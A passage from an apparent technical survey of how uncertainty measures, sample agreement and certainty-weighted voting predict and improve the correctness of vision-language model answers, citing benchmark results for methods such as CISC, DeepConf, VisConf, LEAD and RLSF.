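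The recovery on MathVista was only 21% and 42%. Masking hides an answer that the reasoning states but not one that it implies, so "12 minus 5" still reveals the 7. Masking can also remove steps of a calculation, which may be why random masking made the ranking worse on MathVista.

The comparison with no reasoning is not exact, because the model sometimes gave different answers when it didn't reason. The test also covers only questions whose reasoning contained the answer, where explicit mentions have the most influence.

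### Where agreement falls short

The pet photos are the clearest exception to agreement's good results. Agreement's PRR fell for all four models when they reasoned, although accuracy rose for three of them. For the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL 8B, agreement scored 0.223 on these photos, while asking the model if its answer was correct scored 0.538. Agreement's calibration still improved on the pet photos, as it did in all 16 pairs, so this is another case of a score becoming better calibrated but worse at ranking.

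Agreement is not always the best score on other questions either. Welch and colleagues also tested sampled entropy, the average negative log-probability of the ten sampled answers. For the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL 8B on MMMU-Pro-Vision, sampled entropy had a PRR of 0.556, up from 0.447 without reasoning and above agreement's 0.455. However, agreement had the higher rank correlation with correctness (0.453 against 0.390). For Qwen3-VL 32B with prompted reasoning, sampled entropy beat agreement on OK-VQA (0.463 against 0.346), and asking the model if it was right beat agreement on MathVista (0.711 against 0.501).

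Measuring agreement between samples also takes many tokens. The reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL 8B writes an average of 1,373 reasoning tokens per MathVista question, so ten samples take nearly 14,000. Asking the model about its answer takes fewer. With prompted reasoning, the PRR of the resulting score rose from 0.473 to 0.557 on MathVista. In the reasoning-trained model, it fell to 0.291 on MathVista and also fell on the other three datasets.

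Repeated sampling can't expose an error that the model makes every time. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of one class of confident errors by instruction-tuned text models persisted across ten samples. Among answers with an average probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for Qwen 8B. Entropy reached 0.686 and 0.732 for the same models. This is a hard test for agreement, because samples seldom differ when the probabilities are that high.

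*Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) points out that a unanimous answer can still ignore decisive visual evidence. For example, if the language prior leads every line of reasoning to "fork", ten samples will all answer "fork" even when no fork is present.

### Do reasoned answers deserve more trust?

Wang and Zhou trusted reasoned paths because they ended in greater certainty, and this worked on maths problems. Welch and colleagues found that the certainty reached through reasoning is often a poor indicator of whether an answer is right. Both results can hold if the certainty margin mainly separates reasoned answers from direct ones.

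In the earlier invented example, reasoned answers were right 60% of the time and direct ones 10%, and the margin depended only on whether the model had reasoned. In a pool with equal numbers of reasoned and direct answers, the margin separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77. Among the reasoned answers, its AUROC is 0.50.

Singal's results for InternVL3 8B offer a rough test, because that model wrote out reasoning for only half of the POPE questions. Entropy at the answer had an AUROC of 0.675 over all its "yes" answers but 0.602 over the reasoned ones. The lower AUROC is expected, but only 17 of the reasoned "yes" answers were false. "Yes" answers without reasoning were also false more often than those with it (13.1% versus 6.0%). The questions the model reasoned about were not a random half, so the two groups may differ in difficulty.

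The explanation is incomplete, because certainty keeps some information about correctness even when all the answers come with reasoning. In the 16 pairs with prompted reasoning, the PRR of entropy was always positive, ranging from 0.016 to 0.425. It would have been zero if certainty only detected reasoning. The remaining information could help explain why choosing by margin still improved Mistral 7B's maths answers when it was prompted to reason.

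A second difficulty is that reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy on questions about images. On OK-VQA, all four models became less accurate but more certain when prompted to reason. InternVL3 9B's accuracy fell from 54.3% to 43.0%. If only some paths include reasoning, a rule that keeps the most certain answer could favour those paths even though they are less accurate.

The figures from Welch and colleagues and from Singal all compare answers to different questions and use entropy or probability instead of the margin, so they don't measure how well the margin works for choosing between two reasoned answers to the same question.

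### Uncertainty inside the reasoning

When the answer token comes too late to show much doubt, the reasoning before it may still show some. Singal compared entropy at the answer with average entropy over all the reasoning tokens. On POPE, using the reasoning tokens raised the AUROC from 0.492 to 0.647 for Qwen3-VL 8B and from 0.716 to 0.759 for GLM-4.1V. For Qwen, the length of the reasoning did better still, at 0.710. In a pilot with a more varied set of 300 questions, entropy in the reasoning scored 0.680 and entropy at the answer 0.595.

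These signals miss errors that the model reaches quickly and without hesitation. For 11 of Qwen's 34 false "yes" answers on POPE, entropy in the reasoning was below the median for its true "yes" answers.

Singal also filtered replies by length. Discarding unclear replies and the longest 20% of the rest left 62.7% of the questions, on which accuracy was 93.8%. But the ordinary Qwen model, filtered by entropy at the answer, was 96.7% accurate on a similar share. For simple questions about objects, answering without reasoning gave more accurate answers and a better indication of which ones were likely to be wrong.

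Xiong and colleagues combine three measures: how evenly the model splits its probability between factual and hedging words while describing the evidence, how much the image changes the answer's probability once that evidence is written, and the entropy at the answer. Their detector learns the typical values of these measures in sound replies and flags unusual combinations. For Idefics2, each measure alone had an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, and the three combined reached 0.947. The detector needs questions with known answers for calibration.

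An average over the whole reasoning does not show where the uncertainty occurs. In *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined transition words such as "therefore" and "however". They sampled reasoning for 700 questions about everyday scenes and 1,000 from MathVista, then analysed a subset of the outputs, counting entropy above 1.0 as high. More than 70% of the transition words had high entropy, and more than 70% of the errors came immediately after such points. The hallucination rate around transition words was three times that in ordinary description.

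This does not show that the uncertainty was about the image. Entropy can be high at a transition just because "so", "thus" and "therefore" would all fit. These words also introduce conclusions, where an earlier misreading of the image may first become visible.

Qian and colleagues report that attention to the image in the network's middle layers was lower at hallucinated words, a sign of weaker grounding. The models rarely corrected themselves afterwards. They reconsidered without prompting in 4 of 63 cases, and when the researchers prompted them to reconsider, they corrected the error in 8 of 72.

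Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Uncertainty*, turned the same observation into a decoding method, Latent Entropy-Aware Decoding (LEAD). The two papers share four authors, so they are not fully independent. LEAD works as follows:

1. At each step of the reasoning, compare the entropy with a reference value, which is reset whenever the method switches mode.
2. If entropy is below the reference, feed the chosen token back into the model as usual.
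3. If entropy is above it, feed back a blend of all the tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. The model then continues without committing to one word.
4. At the start of each blended phase, mix in a visual cue with a weight of 0.4.
5. Stay in normal mode for a minimum number of steps before blending again, and end the reasoning after about five switches.

For example, if "fork" has a probability of 0.6 and "spoon" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "fork" plus 0.4 times the vector for "spoon".

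Xu and colleagues tested LEAD on five reasoning VLMs with about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose by 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points. R1-Onevision's accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.9%, and its score on MMHalu, a hallucination test graded from 0 to 6, rose from 3.52 to 3.80.

Much of the benefit came from the visual cue. Without it, R1-Onevision's MMHalu score was 3.59, so blending contributed 0.07 of the 0.28-point gain. On VStar, a test of visual search, blending contributed 1.0 of the 4.7 percentage points gained. The cue is the average vector of the special tokens that mark where an image goes. It is the same for every photo, so it can prompt the model to use the image but carries no information about what the image shows.

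Qian and colleagues instead train the model to attend to the image when it is uncertain. Their method, V-STAR, rewards attention to the image in the middle layers at high-entropy steps. It also inserts an instruction to reconsider after some transition words, then deletes the instruction from the training text so that the model learns to reconsider without being told to. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the MMHalu score rose from 3.50 to 4.12 and accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 83.1% to 87.6%. Training with only a reward for correct answers raised the MMHalu score to 3.81, so the parts of V-STAR that target uncertainty account for half of its gain on MMHalu.

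## Weighting votes by certainty over many sampled solutions

In weighted voting, each sampled solution votes for its final answer, and votes from more certain solutions count more. This builds on plain majority voting over sampled reasoning, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced. In that paper's tests on arithmetic and commonsense questions, five or ten samples usually brought most of the gain in accuracy.

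Suppose a VLM counts the boats in a photo five times:

| Sample | Answer | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | three | 0.45 |
| 2 | three | 0.40 |
| 3 | three | 0.35 |
| 4 | four | 0.90 |
| 5 | four | 0.80 |

A plain vote picks "three" by three votes to two. The certainties sum to 1.20 for "three" and 1.70 for "four", so the weighted vote picks "four".

The result of the vote depends on the spread of the scores as well as their order. If every "three" solution scored 15 and every "four" solution scored 17, "three" would win by 45 to 34, even though the "four" solutions would still be more certain. Anyone designing a weighting rule therefore has to decide how much a difference in certainty should count.

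CoT-decoding and MVP also add up certainty, but they measure it at the answer token, where written reasoning tends to push it close to 1. Three methods from 2025, all from research on text-only models, measure certainty elsewhere.

### Asking the model to rate each solution

Confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), the method of Taubenfeld and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Sample several solutions.
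2. Score each one with P(True), here the probability of "1" when a short added prompt asks the model to rate its solution 0 or 1.
3. Convert the ratings into weights with softmax at a temperature T.
4. Add up the results for each answer and return the answer with the highest total.

The score comes from a single new token, but the model computes it with the whole solution as input, so both the reasoning and the answer can affect it.

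The temperature controls how much a difference in certainty counts. In the boat example, "four" gets 98% of the weight at a temperature of 0.1, 51% at 1, and 41% at 10, where "three" wins. A very high temperature gives the same result as the plain vote, while a very low one gives the answer from the most certain solution. P(True) ratings lie close together, so they need a low temperature. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned the temperature for each model and score on a tenth of their data.

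They compared P(True) with three other scores on four sets of questions, two of them on maths. For each score, the table shows within-question discrimination (how often the score favoured the right solution), the number of plain votes needed to match ten weighted ones, and the relative gain in accuracy with ten samples.

| Score | Right solution favoured | Plain votes to match ten | Relative gain |
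|---|---|---|---|
| Written rating, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 11.1 | 0.2% |
| Written rating, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 14.4 | 0.4% |
| Length-adjusted probability of the output | 59.0% | 14.6 | 0.8% |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 18.6 | 1.1% |

Within-question discrimination ranked the four scores in the same order as their usefulness for voting, but calibration did not. Even the best score was wrong in more than a third of pairs, yet using it cut the number of samples by 46%. The relative gain in accuracy was much smaller, at 1.1%, which would raise an accuracy of 70% to 70.8%. Extra unweighted votes add little after the first few, so matching even a small gain takes many more samples.

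Two people who didn't know the model's ratings also read 90 of the solutions. They found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of those the model had rated low relative to its other solutions, and in 33% of those it had rated high. Low-rated solutions more often skipped calculations or gave answers that were not among the options. Wavering between options, which a reader might take as the clearest sign of doubt, was not strongly associated with low ratings.

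### Ranking solutions by self-certainty

Kang and colleagues use self-certainty, which is averaged over every token of the output, so it covers the reasoning as well as the answer. When they chose among Llama 3.1 8B's solutions by highest self-certainty alone, the chosen solution was right 52.7% of the time on average across four maths and code benchmarks, compared with 56.2% for a plain vote.

They therefore combine the score with voting, using ranks to avoid the problem of scale. With N solutions, the one ranked r-th by self-certainty casts

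votes = (N − r + 1)ᵖ

Setting p to 0 gives every solution an equal vote, while a very large p selects the top-ranked solution's answer. In the boat example, a p of 0.3 gives "three" 3.62 votes and "four" 3.14. With a p of 1.2, "four" wins instead, by 12.2 votes to 7.0. Kang and colleagues suggest 0.3 for up to 16 samples and 1.2 for 32 or more.

The gain over a plain vote was small. With a p of 1.2, average accuracy rose from 56.2% to 56.5%. A p of 2 lowered it to 55.7%, so a poor choice of p can cost more than a good one brings. The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, also show the effect of other ways to combine the scores:

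| Rule | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Mean self-certainty per answer | 46.9% | 32.9% |
| Sum of self-certainty | 59.1% | 63.5% |
| Ranked votes, p = 1.2 | 58.9% | 64.1% |

The mean got much worse with more samples, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that occur only once, and one of them is likely to have an unusually high score.

Self-certainty has a clearer advantage where voting is impossible. Sampled programs are rarely identical, so there is no majority. On a code-writing benchmark, choosing the program with the highest self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both models tested.

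### Scoring the weakest stretch

An average over thousands of tokens can hide the point where a solution went wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, look for that point. Their method, DeepConf, has four steps:

1. Score each token with the certainty score that Du and colleagues later used, the average of −log p over the k most likely tokens.
2. Average these scores over a sliding window, for instance of 2,048 tokens.
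3. Score the solution by its lowest window or by the mean of its lowest tenth of windows. A third option uses only the last 2,048 tokens.
4. Keep the top 10% or 90% of solutions, then add up their scores for each answer.

Low windows often contain repeated words such as "wait", "however" and "think again".

The table shows percentage accuracy on two maths contests, with 512 solutions per problem. The last column gives the accuracy when each solution is scored by its final 2,048 tokens and only the top 10% are kept.

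| Model | Contest | One solution | Plain vote | Weighted by overall average | Top 10% by final tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

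Weighting by the overall average changed accuracy by 0.4 points or less in all 14 pairs of model and test, perhaps because the averages were as close together as the 15 and 17 in the boat example. Discarding 90% of the solutions had much larger effects, both good and bad. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to wrong solutions with high certainty, and recommend keeping 90% of the solutions as the safer choice. HMMT 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. They repeated the test 64 times with different samples, but always on the same 30 problems.

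DeepConf can also save tokens by stopping weak solutions early. It first completes 16 solutions and sets a threshold based on the least certain window in each. It then cuts off any later solution when the certainty of its current window falls below the threshold, and stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the vote weight or the total reaches 512 solutions. The strict version, which sets the threshold so that only the top 10% of the first 16 would pass, used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 512 solutions. Its accuracy was lower in 3 of 12 comparisons, by at most 0.9 points.

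### Weighted votes on image questions

In *VisConf*, Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on three small VLMs: Qwen2.5-VL 3B, InternVL3 8B and Gemma 4 E2B. The questions came from MathVista, MMMU-Pro and MMStar, which mix reasoning with perception. The table shows accuracy averaged over the models, the benchmarks, and votes of 8, 16 and 32 solutions.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
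| One random solution | 50.80% |
| Highest self-certainty | 52.83% |
| Plain vote | 55.38% |
| Votes ranked by self-certainty, p = 1.2 | 55.74% |
| Votes ranked by VisConf | 56.36% |

As in the tests on text by Kang and colleagues, self-certainty alone does worse than a plain vote. Ranking the votes by self-certainty adds 0.36 points, so nearly all the benefit comes from voting itself.

Certainty adds so little because it barely separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. For Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the most certain quarter of solutions was only 3.5 points more accurate than the least certain quarter. VisConf multiplies self-certainty by the share of attention that goes to the image, and an uncalibrated version of this score widened the gap to 6.0 points. But attention to the image doesn't guarantee a correct reading of it, and Usman and colleagues note that a model may attend more to an image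 because the model is uncertain.

Du and colleagues also weight each solution's vote by its average certainty. They report an overall gain of 8.8% on four benchmarks, but their system also retrains the model and uses a second, expert model to vote and criticise, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of the weighting.

*You Only Think Once* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes YOTO, a method that learns its vote weights from data. YOTO uses the model's internal state and seven features, such as first-token entropy, to estimate the chance that each short answer is correct. It adds up the estimates for matching answers until one answer's total reaches 2, which takes at least three matching answers. If no answer reaches 2 after four attempts, the model tries one long line of reasoning, which YOTO abandons if failure looks likely. On MathVision, a set of visual maths problems, Qwen3.5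 2B scored 57.3% with YOTO, 54.5% with a plain vote over eight short answers and 40.1% with long reasoning alone. Plain voting again accounts for most of the improvement over long reasoning.

These benchmarks emphasize reasoning, so they don't show whether voting helps perception. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) covers both reasoning and perception. The table gives the mean accuracy, in percent, of the paper's seven Qwen models, which range from 2 to 72 billion parameters. WeMath tests maths, LogicVista tests logic, and RealWorldQA tests understanding of spatial relations in everyday scenes.

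| Benchmark | Direct answer | One reasoned answer | Vote over reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 59.2 | 70.6 | 73.8 |
| LogicVista | 41.4 | 52.5 | 56.7 |
| HallusionBench | 71.4 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| RealWorldQA | 70.7 | 68.2 | 70.4 |

On maths and logic, reasoning helps a great deal and voting adds three to four points. On RealWorldQA, reasoning lowers the score by 2.5 points and voting recovers 2.2, so the two together score slightly below a direct answer. The gains on maths do not carry over to simple perception, at least for these models. The harm was smaller for GPT-5.2, a stronger model.

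Other studies also found limited gains. Tong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, took 16 samples from each of seven VLMs on six benchmarks. Voting gained 2% to 4% when the models reasoned and often less than 1% when they answered directly, because the direct answers were nearly all the same. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) found only small improvements, in niche categories, on the perception benchmark MMBench. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) found that majority voting soon stopped improving with more samples on hard questions about position in V*, a visual search test.

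The format of sampled answers can affect accuracy more than how their votes are weighted. Zheng and Kurban (2026), in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, had Qwen2.5-VL 7B answer questions about text in photos. Voting over reasoned answers gave 54.4% accuracy, and adding short direct answers to the pool raised it to 87.6%. Their grading required a match with a reference answer, which may have penalised wordy replies. On three other benchmarks, adding the short answers changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

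### When many samples share one misreading

Random sampling varies the words a model writes, but every sample starts from the same visual tokens. Suppose a gauge shows 40 and those tokens make it look like 60. Most solutions will then start from 60, and the rest of the calculation can be correct. Each step is easy to predict from the one before, so certainty can be high whether it is measured at the answer, across the whole output or in the least certain stretch. Asking the model to rate its solution is unlikely to catch the error, because the rating depends on the same visual tokens.

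Mistakes in reasoning are sometimes easier to detect. In an algebra example from Kang and colleagues, an error in the first step lowered self-certainty in the later steps, even though those were correct.

Misreadings of the image are common. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's errors on MathVista to perception, and notes that the reasoning steps after a misreading may still look consistent. Models also seldom return to the image. When Sammani and colleagues deleted the visual tokens partway through the reasoning, accuracy clearly fell if the deletion came early, but barely changed if it came after about 200 generated tokens.

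When most solutions share the same misreading, sampling more of them makes the vote more likely to be wrong. If each solution independently has a 30% chance of reading the gauge correctly, and all the others read 60, a majority vote is right 16% of the time with five solutions and about 2% of the time with 25. Weighting the votes by certainty can reverse the result only if the model is much more certain of the correct readings than of the misreadings.

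An example from Zheng and Kurban shows how hard it is for certainty weighting to overturn a wrong majority. The prompt states that a seed grows into a tree, but the image supports the answer "leaf". Five of eight solutions give "seed", in line with the language prior, and three give "leaf". If each vote's weight is a probability, "leaf" can total at most 3, so "seed" wins whenever its five votes have an average certainty above 0.6.

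Tong and colleagues give a mathematical account of the problem. They define the correlation between two samples' correctness as

ρ = (P(both right) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

where p is the accuracy of a single sample. If ρ is 1, all samples are right or wrong together and voting gains nothing. In their experiments, voting helped less as ρ rose, and large models tended to have highly correlated answers.

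They also state that with uncorrelated samples and a p above chance, the vote approaches perfect accuracy. This also requires that no wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose a model choosing among three options gives the right answer 40% of the time and the two wrong answers 50% and 10% of the time. It is above the chance level of 33%, but a large vote will almost always pick the more common wrong answer. When samples share a misreading, their errors concentrate on one answer in this way.

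Changing the image between samples is one possible remedy. Zheng and Kurban cropped images, masked the background and adjusted brightness, then favoured answers that stayed the same across these changes. This did no better than sampling the same number of short answers with the original image. On ViLP, a benchmark designed so that language priors conflict with the image, the method scored 52.3% with altered images, compared with 53.7% for sampling with the original.

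Tong and colleagues instead combine several models. They take 16 answers from each and use the answer from the model whose answers vary least. This beat a plain vote and often the best single model. But a model that repeats one misreading 16 times would count as perfectly certain under this rule. Different models can also make the same mistake. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* identifies 11 questions on which three separately trained VLMs were all certain, wrong and insensitive to the relevant part of the image.

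### Training on the model's own certainty

Developers can also use certainty to train a model, so that it only has to generate one answer per question afterwards. In reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF), which van Niekerk and colleagues first posted in July 2025, CoT-decoding produces ten outputs for each training question, and a program ranks them by the margin at the answer. A reward model learns to prefer the higher-ranked outputs, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The procedure does not use the correct answers to the training questions.

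The table gives accuracy in percent, with calibration error in brackets. All the questions are text-only.

| Model and test | Greedy, before | CoT-decoding, ten paths | Greedy, after RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6 (12.2) | 89.2 (10.9) | 88.1 (12.5) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7 (42.9) | 58.5 (41.5) | 58.6 (41.9) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4 (20.8) | 77.8 (22.2) | 78.1 (18.4) |
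| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0 (16.1) | 96.3 (3.0) | 97.0 (5.1) |

On GSM8K, RLSF achieved most or all of CoT-decoding's gain with the same compute as ordinary greedy decoding. Calibration improved a lot on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but hardly changed on GSM8K. A simpler variant that trains directly on the ranked pairs, without a reward model, lowered accuracy on GSM8K for both models. Part of RLSF's benefit may come from teaching models to write out their reasoning, since paths that include reasoning tend to have larger margins.

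The method ranks outputs without checking whether they are right, so training favours the most certain of the ten even when it is wrong. For the photo of a dinner table without a fork, this could reward the model for relying on its language prior.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) groups related methods as reinforcement learning from internal feedback, where the reward is self-certainty, low entropy or agreement with the majority. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports training runs on two small models in which self-certainty rose while accuracy on MATH fell to zero. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), training on self-certainty raised the self-certainty scores of both right and wrong programs and narrowed the gap between them, which certainty-weighted voting needs to favor right answers.

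*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports training runs that treated the majority answer as correct. Accuracy first improved and then collapsed, and the majority answers became less and less accurate before the collapse. When the researchers removed the wrong majority answers from training, performance stayed stable, so the main cause of the collapse was reinforcement of the model's own errors.

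RLSF is less prone to this loop because it ranks the outputs of a frozen model, so the preferences don't shift during training. But any errors in the original ranking remain.

### Cost in samples and tokens

| Method | Solutions per question | Extra work | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 5 to 10 for most of the gain | None | Baseline |
| CISC with P(True) | 10 | About 20 tokens to read and one to write per solution | Matches 18.6 plain votes |
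| Votes ranked by self-certainty | 8 to 64 | No extra tokens, but needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Slightly higher accuracy |
| DeepConf, strict | 16 complete, up to 512 in total | Running average of certainty | 44% to 85% fewer tokens than 512 plain votes |
| RLSF | 1 | Ten outputs per training question, plus training | Most of CoT-decoding's gain on GSM8K |

DeepConf's savings look large because the baseline uses so many tokens. On AIME 2025, DeepConf cut GPT-OSS-120B's total from 323 million tokens to 49 million. Generating one solution per problem would take about 0.63 million tokens, with 91.8% accuracy. DeepConf uses 78 times as many tokens to reach 97.9%.

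For VLMs, even a small gain in accuracy can reduce the number of samples needed. On two of the three models Usman and colleagues tested, votes ranked by self-certainty were more accurate with 16 solutions than plain votes with 32, and votes ranked by VisConf were on all three. In Sammani and colleagues' tests, a vote over reasoned answers took 17 to 89 seconds per question, depending on the model, while a direct answer took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and was slightly more accurate on RealWorldQA.
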